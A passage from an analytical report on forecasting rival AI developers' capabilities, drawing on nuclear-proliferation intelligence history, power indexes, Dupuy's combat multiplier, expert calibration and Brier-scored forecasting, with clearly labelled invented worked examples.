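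R. Scott Kemp disputes that such obstacles generally stop a determined country. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes and found that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly built working machines, many of them without foreign help. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who had developed a centrifuge while the Soviets held him after the war, rebuilt it with a small group at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. He brought his tacit knowledge with him, so his case also fits the sociologists' argument. Kemp's other cases challenge that argument more, because those teams acquired the skill themselves through trial and error.

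Kemp and the sociologists are partly describing different tasks. A team can build one simple centrifuge and learn from its failures without being able to run thousands of them or make a weapon. Kemp's history also suggests that Libya did so badly because it tried to buy finished equipment, and so missed much of the practice that other countries got from building their own. A working machine designed by a small local team is therefore better evidence of skill than a large stock of imported equipment. A low import count is also weak evidence that a programme is making no progress.

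### How often American estimates were wrong

Individual cases can't show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Montgomery and Adam Mount examined US estimates for 16 of the 25 states believed to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found overestimates much more often than underestimates or correct estimates. According to Koch, by 2010 Montgomery had counted overestimates for nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. That is 56%, but with such a small sample the 95% range is roughly 33% to 77%, even if the countries are treated as independent cases.

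The main causes of errors in the estimates were related to policy, though culture and organisation also contributed. Montgomery noticed, for example, that American warnings about North Korean enrichment became more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and he thought at the time that the warnings were probably exaggerated. But North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant in November 2010, months after he expressed his doubts. Researchers can therefore misjudge an estimate too, especially while the programme is secret.

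By contrast, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that analysts habitually exaggerated only where they expected an arms race. More information about a country's intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee overestimated how quickly India could test a nuclear device and underestimated its willingness to do so. In July 1965 the committee thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which the study considers an overestimate. In 1969 it thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years, and promised ministers at least six months' warning of most kinds of test. India exploded a device in May 1974, and ministers received no such warning.

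These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount counted countries, so a state with one bad estimate carries the same weight as a state with 30. They also looked only at states that had tried to build weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' intentions from 1957 to 1966, and found that nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Correctly predicting that a country will not seek nuclear weapons is often easy. But accuracy also rose sharply between the late 1950s and the 1960s, which the study attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. These results are too inconsistent to justify a general correction upwards or downwards.

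### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The Soviet case resembles the assessment of Chinese AI developers. Analysts in both cases counted a scarce input, knew that export controls restricted it, and could easily miss supplies from abroad. A survey of Soviet geology would leave out Saxon ore, just as a count of the chips inside China leaves out compute rented overseas. A follower also benefits from knowing that something can be done. The Soviets knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and DeepSeek knew after o1 that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile.

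Policy puts similar pressure on estimates of AI developers. Officials who have restricted chip exports may want to believe that the restrictions work, while those who want tighter ones may prefer to stress how quickly rivals are advancing. An assessor should therefore be most careful with an estimate that supports what its sponsor already wants to do.

The argument about tacit knowledge is the one most affected by AI being software. Libya could not use its centrifuge parts without skilled people, whereas copied model weights need little more than suitable hardware to run. Open-source training programs also contain much of the practical experience that each weapons programme had to gain for itself. But neither the weights nor the programs give a developer the judgement to design the next model. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably a weaker barrier to matching an existing AI model than to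 matching a weapon, and matters more for a developer that wants to keep up afterwards without copying.

The analysts of 1949 had no Soviet bomb to test, so they had to infer everything from inputs and organisation. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so a judgement of DeepSeek's management should hardly change the estimate of that model's capability. But anyone assessing DeepSeek's unreleased models is in much the same position as the 1949 analysts.

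AI also develops much faster. The 46-month error in the Soviet estimate is almost six times the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4 Pro, so an AI forecast with an error that large would be useless. Evidence about an organisation goes out of date sooner too. A year-old account of a developer's staff may describe a team that has since left, whereas a plutonium factory took years to build and was hard to change. But new models appear every few months, so assessors can quickly find out whether they were right. American analysts waited almost three years after their first estimate of the Soviet bomb to find out.

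A first nuclear test is a clear event with a date, and even a crude bomb made the Soviet Union a nuclear power. AI capability has no equivalent threshold that everyone accepts. An assessor can correctly predict when a rival will match a given model but misjudge whether that matters, because the leader may have a much better model by then.

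## Combining the evidence into one estimate

The earlier steps produce a chip count, an efficiency factor, some management scores and a lag in months, which can't simply be added together. An analyst can combine them in four main ways.

| Method | How it combines the evidence | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Experts rate each area, then judge the whole | Nobody else can recalculate the overall rating |
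| Weighted index | Multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results | A strength in one area can make up for a fatal weakness in another |
| Multiplier | Divides actual results by the results expected from resources | The number that explains a result comes from that same result |
| Probabilistic model | Gives each input a range and calculates the range of the answer | The answer's range is wrong if the inputs share errors |

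### Scorecards

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the United States and China on seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomics, and military and security. The bank's analysts mark which country is ahead in each area and which way the balance is moving, and describe these ratings as their own qualitative assessments. Overall, they give the United States a meaningful lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people believe.

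A scorecard can include factors that nobody knows how to quantify, and this one shows trends as well as current positions. But it has no rule for combining the separate ratings into an overall one, so two readers could accept every one of them and still disagree about who is ahead.

The dimensions also overlap, as JPMorganChase acknowledges. Energy limits how much hardware a country can run, and export controls determine which hardware its developers can buy. A single new export rule could therefore worsen China's ratings for policy, hardware and models, making one setback look like three.

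### Weighted indexes

Anyone with the data can recalculate an index. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, compared 25 countries for Harvard's Belfer Center. For each measure, the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. The AI score is the weighted sum of eight parts:

| Part | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
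| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's models beat others on benchmarks |
| Global role | 2.5% | Summits, safety commitments and leadership of initiatives |
| Regulation | 2.5% | AI laws passed |

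Some of these are poor substitutes for what an assessor wants to know. Rosenbach and colleagues concede that publication counts miss practical expertise and supercomputer rankings miss much of the compute used for AI. They estimated missing figures from variables such as GDP and population, so part of the index measures the size of the economy.

Adding the scores would be misleading even with better data, because compute and skill multiply each other's effect, and a country with none of one gets nothing from the other. A country with no computing power could not train a frontier model, but it would still get 35 points out of 100 if it came first in publications and internet use.

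The weights are also opinions. *Models, Data, and War*, a critique of defence analysis by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), would class them as "quantified judgment" rather than numbers based on scientific fact. For Stanford University's index, four senior team members each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the index uses the median (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). They gave education a low weight because its data covered too few countries, even though they thought it important.

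A country's rank can depend heavily on how an index weights its parts. In Fierce Network's opinion article *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), the United States comes third if AI and compute get most of the weight and tenth if all six parts count equally.

Index scores are also hard to compare over time. Stanford's tool gave the United States 70.06 and China 40.17 for 2023. A later edition gave them 78.60 and 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. China's score fell from 57% of the American one to 47%, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers got worse, because the tool rescales every measure against the leading country. If American investment grew from 100 to 200 while China's grew from 50 to 60, China's investment score would fall from 50 to 30.

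Averaging can also merge questions that an assessor needs to keep separate. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) convert market shares into scores from 0 to 4 and average them. For AI models, China and a group of countries led by the United States both score 2.7. They also report that American developers are using their superior compute to extend their lead at the frontier. The two findings are compatible because the score covers adoption as well as quality, and many people use Chinese open-weight models. An official worried about the strongest cyber model would therefore learn little from the tie.

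### RAND's framework for converting resources into power

RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000), by Ashley Tellis and colleagues, treats power as something a country produces in stages. The country starts with resources such as technology, enterprise, skilled people, money and materials. The state's ability to mobilise them depends on outside threats, the government's ability to set goals and raise revenue, and the ideas that hold the country together. The armed forces then receive budgets, staff, research institutes and equipment, and turn them into fighting ability through strategy, training, organisation and innovation.

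This framework fits AI developers better than an index does, because a failure at one stage limits every later stage. For example, a developer can't run experiments on chips left in a warehouse, and experiments don't improve a model if managers ignore the results. The framework also requires an analyst to specify what the capability is for, as Marshall wanted. But it provides only indicators for each stage, not a way to work out how much each stage contributes to the next, so it is more useful as a checklist than for calculating an estimate.

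The model of national AI power in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) has a similar gap. It treats skilled staff, electricity and water as limits on growth, so plenty of chips can't make up for a shortage of electricity. However, it measures national power mainly by total compute and leaves out improvements in training methods. Clancy and Naugle have not yet quantified the relationships in the model.

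### Dupuy's multiplier

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy did put a number on conversion. His combat effectiveness value compares how well an army did with how well its numbers, weapons and position suggested it should do:

CEV = actual combat power ratio / theoretical combat power ratio

Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, gives the American Civil War battle of Antietam as an example. The Union general McClellan had 89,000 men against Lee's 39,000, but Lee was defending. Allowing for this, Dupuy put the Confederates' theoretical power at 0.71 of the Union's. He rated the actual result, from ground held, casualties and success in the mission, at 1.16 to 1 in their favour:

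CEV = 1.16 / 0.71 ≈ 1.63

Lee's army therefore fought as if it were 63% stronger than it looked. Dupuy assumed that the soldiers on both sides were equally good and credited the whole difference to the generals, rating Lee 10 and McClellan 6. Someone who thought the Confederate soldiers were better could use the same figure to argue for a smaller difference between the generals.

He found that German forces in the Second World War averaged about 1.2 against the Western Allies. In one German corps's eight-day offensive at Kursk in 1943, 100 Germans were worth about 240 comparably equipped Soviet soldiers, a value of 2.4. The Germans still lost the wider battle because the Soviets had far more troops, so an analyst who judged only troop quality would have picked the wrong winner.

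The efficiency factor for AI developers works in much the same way and has the same weakness. Critics call such values circular, because the analyst calculates the value from the outcome and then uses it to explain the outcome. Saying that DeepSeek did well because its efficiency factor was high only restates that it did well for its compute. The multiplier also includes the effects of surprise, luck and anything else missing from the theoretical ratio.

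Using the multiplier to predict a different battle, or a different AI model, is not circular, because the prediction can fail. It will fail if the multiplier changes too much from case to case. When The Dupuy Institute applied a version of Dupuy's combat model to the fighting at Belleau Wood in 1918, the US Marines usually had a higher multiplier than the Germans, but the size of their advantage varied.

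The Dupuy Institute's *Response 2 (Performance of Armies)* raises two further problems. People had to accept Dupuy's whole combat model before they could accept his values, and many who disliked his conclusions didn't accept the model. The values also compare armies that fought each other, so they can't rank all armies from best to worst. Efficiency factors measured against small developers have the same limit, so an analyst has to divide the rival's factor by the leader's before comparing the two.

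The institute addressed the first problem by comparing statistics from dozens of engagements without using the model. An AI analyst can similarly check whether a rival's advantage appears in simple comparisons of models with similar compute.

### Probabilistic models and Cooke's method

In a probabilistic model, the analyst keeps the multiplier but gives every input a range, then calculates how far the estimate could vary. Some inputs, such as the gain from distillation, have never been measured for a rival's best model, so their ranges have to come from experts.

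The mathematician Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes his method for deciding how much weight to give each expert. For every unknown quantity, each expert gives a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Some of the questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't.

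For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p))

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have fallen in each. χ² is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

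Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten seed questions. For the first expert, one correct answer falls below the range, four in its lower part, four in its upper part and one above it, which gives a calibration of 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so the counts are three, two, two and three, and the calibration is only 0.002.

Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well just by giving very wide ranges. Calibration usually varies between experts far more than the second score does. The overconfident expert above would therefore have almost no influence on the group's answer, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

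Good seed questions about AI developers have numerical answers that will soon become public. Before MiniMax and Z.ai published their prospectuses, an organiser could have asked experts how much each company spent on research compute. An organiser could also ask for a new model's score on a held-out benchmark when an evaluator has run the test but not yet published the result.

The method's weakness is that an expert who estimates spending well may estimate the effect of copied outputs badly, and nobody can write a seed question about that effect until someone measures it. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, perhaps because they read the same reports.

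### A worked estimate

Everything in this example is invented, including the ranges. The rival's efficiency factor comes from models it trained before it started copying the leader's outputs, so the factor excludes gains from distillation.

| Invented input | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute divided by the rival's | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| Rival's own efficiency factor, relative to the leader | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 |
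| Further gain from distillation | 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 |
| Yearly growth in the leader's effective compute | 15 times | treated as exact |

The leader has 8 times the compute, but the rival gets more from each operation:

effective ratio = 8 / (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 3.56

The leader therefore has about 3.6 times the rival's effective compute. The lag is the time the leader took to grow by that amount:

lag = ln 3.56 / ln 15 ≈ 0.47 years, or 5.6 months

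The forecast for a new model trained without distillation from copied outputs is a ratio of 8 / 1.5 ≈ 5.3 and a lag of 7.4 months.

To find the range, the analyst works with logarithms, because the inputs multiply each other and their ranges are symmetrical in that sense. The compute ratio could be half or twice the middle estimate. If each error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle:

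- compute ratio: ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42
- efficiency: ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42
- distillation: ln 1.5 / 1.645 ≈ 0.25

If the three errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.645. Multiplying by 12 / ln 15 converts this to 2.86 months. The 90% range for the lag is 5.6 ± 1.645 × 2.86, or 0.9 to 10.3 months. The chance that the rival is already ahead is about 2.5%.

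An analyst with limited time should work on the compute or efficiency estimate first. Compute and efficiency each account for 43% of the combined estimate's variance (the squared standard deviation), while distillation accounts for only 15%. Knowing the gain from distillation exactly would only cut the standard deviation from 2.9 months to 2.6.

The range leaves out uncertainty about the leader's growth. With the same effective ratio, the lag would be 7.3 months if the leader's effective compute grew 8-fold a year and 4.1 months if it grew 41-fold, and published estimates of progress in methods are consistent with both rates. A full model would also use a range for growth, while a short one should at least include the lag for a slow and a fast rate.

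### Counting the same evidence twice

The range of 0.9 to 10.3 months is right only if the errors in compute and efficiency are independent, which they often aren't. If the analyst has missed half of the rival's chips, the compute estimate is half the true figure, and the efficiency factor calculated from it is twice the true figure. These errors cancel when the analyst multiplies the two estimates.

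In the extreme case they cancel completely, leaving only the uncertainty about distillation, and the 90% range shrinks to 3.8–7.4 months. The analyst who assumed independence got a range more than twice as wide. But the smaller range is probably too narrow, since it assumes that the analyst can read effective compute from a test score without error. The right width will usually lie between the two, depending on how far both figures rely on the same chip count.

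Shared errors are most dangerous when new evidence arrives. Suppose the analyst learns that the rival has had twice as many chips as everyone thought, so the compute ratio is 4. Changing only that figure would cut the lag from 5.6 months to 2.5. But if the rival already had those chips when it trained its earlier models, it must have used them half as well as the analyst thought. Its efficiency factor falls to 0.75, and the lag is still 5.6 months:

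4 / (0.75 × 1.5) ≈ 3.56

If the chips are new, the efficiency factor stays at 1.5, and 2.5 months is a reasonable forecast for when the rival has trained a model on them. The analyst therefore needs to find out when the chips arrived as well as how many there are.

An analyst can also count distillation twice, because the efficiency factor of the rival's latest model already includes it. In this example, that combined factor would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. An analyst who multiplied it by another 1.5 for distillation would estimate a lag of 3.8 months, nearly two months too short.

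### Adding a measured lag

Suppose, again with invented figures, that evaluators have also tested the rival's latest model and measured a lag of 8 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months that allows for both the choice of tests and statistical error. The estimate from resources is 5.6 months, with a standard deviation of 2.9 months.

The difference of 2.4 months is smaller than the standard deviation of such a difference (3.5 months), so the two estimates are compatible. If they differed by eight or ten months, the analyst should look for a mistake before averaging them.

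If the errors are independent, each estimate should get a weight proportional to one divided by its variance:

- from resources: 1 / 2.9² ≈ 0.12
- from tests: 1 / 2² = 0.25

The tests get about two-thirds of the total weight, and the combined lag is 7.2 months. Its standard deviation is 1 / √(0.12 + 0.25) ≈ 1.65 months, which gives a 90% range of 4.5 to 9.9 months, narrower than either estimate's own range.

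The two estimates are not independent if the same test scores went into both. In the extreme case above, where the compute errors cancel, the resource estimate is largely an old test score converted into months. The estimates are also not independent if both assume the same release date for the leader's model, or if one faulty benchmark affected both.

If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combined estimate is 7.6 months, with a range of 4.4 to 10.8. That range is barely narrower than the 4.7 to 11.3 from the tests alone. Once the correlation reaches about 0.7, the resource estimate adds nothing. Analysts rarely know the correlation, so they should try several values and report how much the answer changes.

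Both estimates must also describe the same model. A test measures a model whose training may have ended months ago, while a chip count may indicate what the rival could train next. If the rival has just doubled its compute, the two figures should differ, and their average would describe neither the released model nor the next one. To forecast the next model, the analyst should check the compute-based method against the released model's test results, then rerun it with the new compute.

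### Adjusting for management and staff

An efficiency factor calculated from a rival's past models already reflects how well its managers and staff worked on those models. If scorers using the management guide then give the company a 4 for allocating compute, the analyst should not raise the factor to reflect that score, because the factor already includes the effect of good allocation.

A management score can still change the estimate if something has happened since the last tested model. Suppose the rival's management has become worse by one standard deviation. The 15% difference in productivity from the factory surveys may not apply to AI developers, but it gives a starting point:

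1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3, and the lag rises from 5.6 months to 6.2

A reorganisation may widen the range more than it moves the middle estimate. If the analyst no longer knows how well the developer will work, the range for its efficiency might widen from 0.75–3 to 0.5–4.5. The 90% range for the lag then widens from 5.6 ± 4.7 months to 5.6 ± 6 months, which includes the possibility that the rival is slightly ahead.

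Management scores are also useful when a developer has released nothing that anyone can test. The analyst can start with the average efficiency of similar developers, adjust it modestly for the scores and keep the range wide. When the developer releases a model, the measured factor should replace most of that guess.

Each piece of evidence should change only one input:

| Evidence | Where it belongs | How it could count twice |
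|---|---|---|
| New export controls | Compute | Lowering efficiency as well because of the same missing chips |
| Engineers diverted to domestic chips since the last tested model | Efficiency | Lowering the management score for the same lost time |
| Senior researchers who left before that model | Already in the efficiency factor | Subtracting their skills again |
| Senior researchers who have left since | Efficiency of the next model | Lowering both a staff score and a management score |
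| Copied outputs | Distillation | Leaving their effect in the efficiency factor |
| A new held-out test score | Measured lag | Also using it to calculate efficiency, then treating the two as independent |

### Reporting the estimate

The American intelligence agencies have a common standard for written analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. Its 2015 version ties words of probability to numbers:

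| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An assessor should give a probability as well as a word such as "likely", which covers everything from slightly better than even to four chances in five. The assessor should also specify a date, a type of model and a test, so that someone can check the statement later. With the invented figures, the combined estimate of 7.2 months gives a probability of about 77% that the lag is more than six months. The assessor could therefore write, "The rival's best released model is likely (77%) to be more than six months behind the leader's on the agreed tests."

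ICD 203 separates the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. The directive tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence, because readers can't tell what "high confidence that it is likely" means. In this example the next sentence might read: "Our confidence is low, because the chip count comes mostly from anonymous sources and nobody has measured the gain from distillation." An analyst can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give a rival a 50% chance of matching the leader next year, but with very low confidence, so one good piece of evidence could change that estimate a lot.

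The directive also requires analysts to point out significant disagreements to the reader. Suppose one team member thinks the evaluators set up the rival's model badly, trusts only the resource estimate, and so puts the probability of a lag above six months at about 45%. The report should give this figure and the reason for it, because a reader may know something about the test setup that resolves the disagreement. The minority view can be correct, as it was in 2002 when centrifuge specialists disagreed with most analysts about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

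An average can hide disagreement. If half the experts expect a lag of 3 months and the other half expect 12, the average is 7.5 months, which none of them expects. In that case, the report should describe both views and the evidence that would decide between them.

Readers also need to know what would change the estimate. JPMorganChase ends each part of its analysis with a short list of developments to watch. A numerical model can go further and show in advance how much each one would matter. These figures are for the resource estimate of 5.6 months:

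| New evidence | New lag |
|---|---|
| The rival trains a model with twice as much compute, all of it newly acquired | 2.5 months |
| The rival loses the benefit of copied outputs for its next model | 7.4 months |
| The leader's effective compute is growing 8-fold a year instead of 15-fold | 7.3 months |
| The rival's management gets worse by one standard deviation | 6.2 months |

Better tests could change the combined estimate more than any management score could. If a new set of held-out benchmarks gave a lag of 5 months instead of 8, with the same standard deviation, the combined estimate would fall from 7.2 months to 5.2. The analyst should write down the rules for updating the estimate before the evidence arrives, while nobody knows which result they will give.

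## Testing whether the estimates are accurate

Most methods of estimating a rival's capability have no track record. To build one, an assessor has to state each estimate precisely enough that it could be shown to be wrong, wait for evidence that settles it, and check whether a simpler method would have been as accurate.

### Evidence that arrives later

| Source | What it reveals | Typical delay |
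|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | The model's capability, size and design | Days to about a year |
| Company filings | Spending, headcount and revenue | 6 to 18 months |
| Former employees | Failed runs, disputes and how leaders allocated chips | Months to years |
| Court records | Internal messages, training data and dates of decisions | One to ten years |
| Opened archives | What a state programme had, and what foreign analysts believed about it | Decades |

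xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after it released the model. Anyone who had estimated the model's size could then check their estimate. But weights don't show how much compute a developer used, and the developer may have improved the model between the date of the estimate and the publication of the weights.

Filings are slower but cover the whole company. When Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, its spending figures were 6 to 18 months old.

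Court cases can expose what people inside a company wrote to each other. In early 2025, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case filed in July 2023, unsealed messages in which Meta staff discussed training on pirated books. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails that were about nine years old. But lawyers choose the documents that help their side, and an American court can't easily make a Chinese developer hand over its messages.

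Former employees know most about management, but they often left because of a disagreement. Archives are the fullest source, but they become available too late to help forecast the next AI model. An assessor can therefore score forecasts of test results within months, but should record judgements about management and check them when a filing or a former employee's account makes that possible.

V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier by DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. Because even the actual lag can be disputed, anyone forecasting it has to specify which test will be used to judge the forecast.

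### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that gives no probability, and readers may misunderstand it too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30%. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in their written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging.

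The usual score for a forecast with a number is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. Suppose an assessor gives a 77% probability that a rival is more than six months behind. The assessor scores 0.05 if the rival is that far behind and 0.59 if it isn't.

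Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100% to sound decisive.

A Brier score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much easier than others. One simple comparison is with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen. If 40% of the events in a set occur, someone who answers 40% every time scores 0.24.

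### How well power indexes predict disputes

Political scientists have tested measures of military power against many more cases than AI analysts have. Their standard measure, the capability ratio, is one country's share of two countries' combined capabilities. It is calculated from an index that averages six indicators: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production.

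Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found the ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. They used machine learning to combine the same data into a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted outcomes about ten times as well. They also repeated 18 published analyses that had used the ratio to control for power. The new score usually fitted better, including on cases left out of the fitting.

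This result is evidence against blaming bad estimates on counting, because the counts contained useful information that the standard formula wasted. An analyst should therefore try combining the numbers better before adding judgements about people. But ten times a very small improvement can still leave most outcomes unexplained. The method also needs a long list of past disputes to learn from, and only about a dozen companies develop frontier AI models. Neither measure includes leadership or training, so the comparison can't show how much either would add.

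Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) offers a simpler correction, which is to subtract the resources a country uses to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley argues that analysts usually count gross resources, which include these, instead of the net resources left for competing with other countries. Nineteenth-century China had a huge economy but still lost wars to Britain and Japan, which had smaller economies but more net resources.

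Since nobody can measure all these costs directly, Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. Suppose one country has a GDP of $10 trillion and a billion people, or $10,000 per person, while another has a GDP of $5 trillion and 100 million people, or $50,000 per person. The second country scores 2.5 times as high on Beckley's measure, despite having half the GDP. He found that the measure correctly predicted the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP or the standard index did. It is still a rough substitute, because a country can be rich per person for reasons that don't help it fight.

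The same distinction should help with chips. For example, a hypothetical developer called Ash has 100,000 chips, but 50,000 serve customers and 20,000 are idle, which leaves 30,000 for research. Another, Birch, has only 60,000 chips, but 15,000 serve customers and 5,000 are idle, which leaves 40,000 for research. Nobody has tested whether net compute, the amount left for research, predicts a developer's next model better than gross compute does. This would be one of the easier tests to run on developers that publish enough data.

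### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. One exception is the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior government officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their unconditional forecasts (those without an "if") in the internal versions of their reports. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

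For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected 3,881 judgements from these reports. They included 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. The main analysis covers the 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, while always giving the average frequency would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes split the score into parts:

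mean Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Discrimination measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that didn't. By this measure, they explained 76% of the variance (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study. Those experts answered different questions, so the comparison is loose.

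Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 25% to 10%, and also moved most other values closer to 0% or 100%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before using the correction. It would have worsened American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb, because those analysts were already too confident in a late date.

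Leaving out unclear forecasts might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge definitely, and giving these partial credit raised the mean score to 0.090. In a separate check, treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores. A more serious limit is that the two outside experts agreed on only 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged. Because only 6% of forecasts were on the wrong side, errors in recording the outcomes could matter, although some of the disagreements may have been about forecasts that the main analysis left out.

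In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them after translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained the result.

These studies give some reason to trust experienced analysts' forecasts of political events up to about a year ahead. They give less reason to trust estimates of secret technical programmes, and they don't show which kinds of evidence made the forecasts accurate.

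### The American forecasting tournaments

Tournaments can answer that last question because the organisers control what each forecaster gets. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete in a forecasting tournament. The questions ranged from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the spread between Spanish and German bond yields. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and most questions had an answer within 12 months.

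The Good Judgment Project won every year by Brier score. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors belonged to the project, describes its experiments. The project randomly assigned volunteers to train in probabilistic reasoning or not, and to work alone or in online teams of about 10 to 15. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and teams beat people working alone in all four years.

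Over half of the gain in accuracy from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing noise, or random inconsistency in people's judgements. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training mainly to reduce bias. Someone assessing rival AI developers might therefore improve accuracy a lot just by asking several people to make the same estimate separately and averaging the results.

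Individual differences in accuracy were also surprisingly consistent, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. A manager can therefore use past scores to decide whose estimates deserve more weight.

The project often pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%. If many people reach 70% from different evidence, they know more together than any one of them does, and the best estimate may be nearer 90%. Teams of the most accurate forecasters had already shared what they knew, so their averages didn't need this adjustment. People who estimate the capability of Chinese developers mostly read the same few evaluations and leaks, so an organiser should adjust their average little, if at all.

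The tournaments did not show that generalists beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, reports that the project's best way of combining forecasts was 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. Popular accounts credit that result to "superforecasters", the project's top 2%, which the review calls a common misconception. The review found few studies that compared experts with generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

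The choice of questions is another limit. The organisers needed clear answers within about a year, which favours visible events such as elections and price changes. Outsiders may not learn in that time whether a laboratory has a strong unreleased model.

### Forecasting with and without the judgements

No tournament has tested whether assessing an AI developer's staff and management improves forecasts. To test this, an organiser could randomly divide forecasters into groups and give everyone the same chip counts, test scores and release dates. One group would also receive a file on the developer's staff and organisation. Another would receive an equally long file of technical background, because people may forecast better simply from spending more time on a question. All the groups would then answer the same questions, and the organiser would compare their Brier scores.

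Suppose the question is whether Birch will release a model that scores at least 60 on a held-out benchmark by 30 June. Forecasters without the staff file say 0.3, and those with it say 0.6. Birch releases such a model:

- without the file: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- with the file: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

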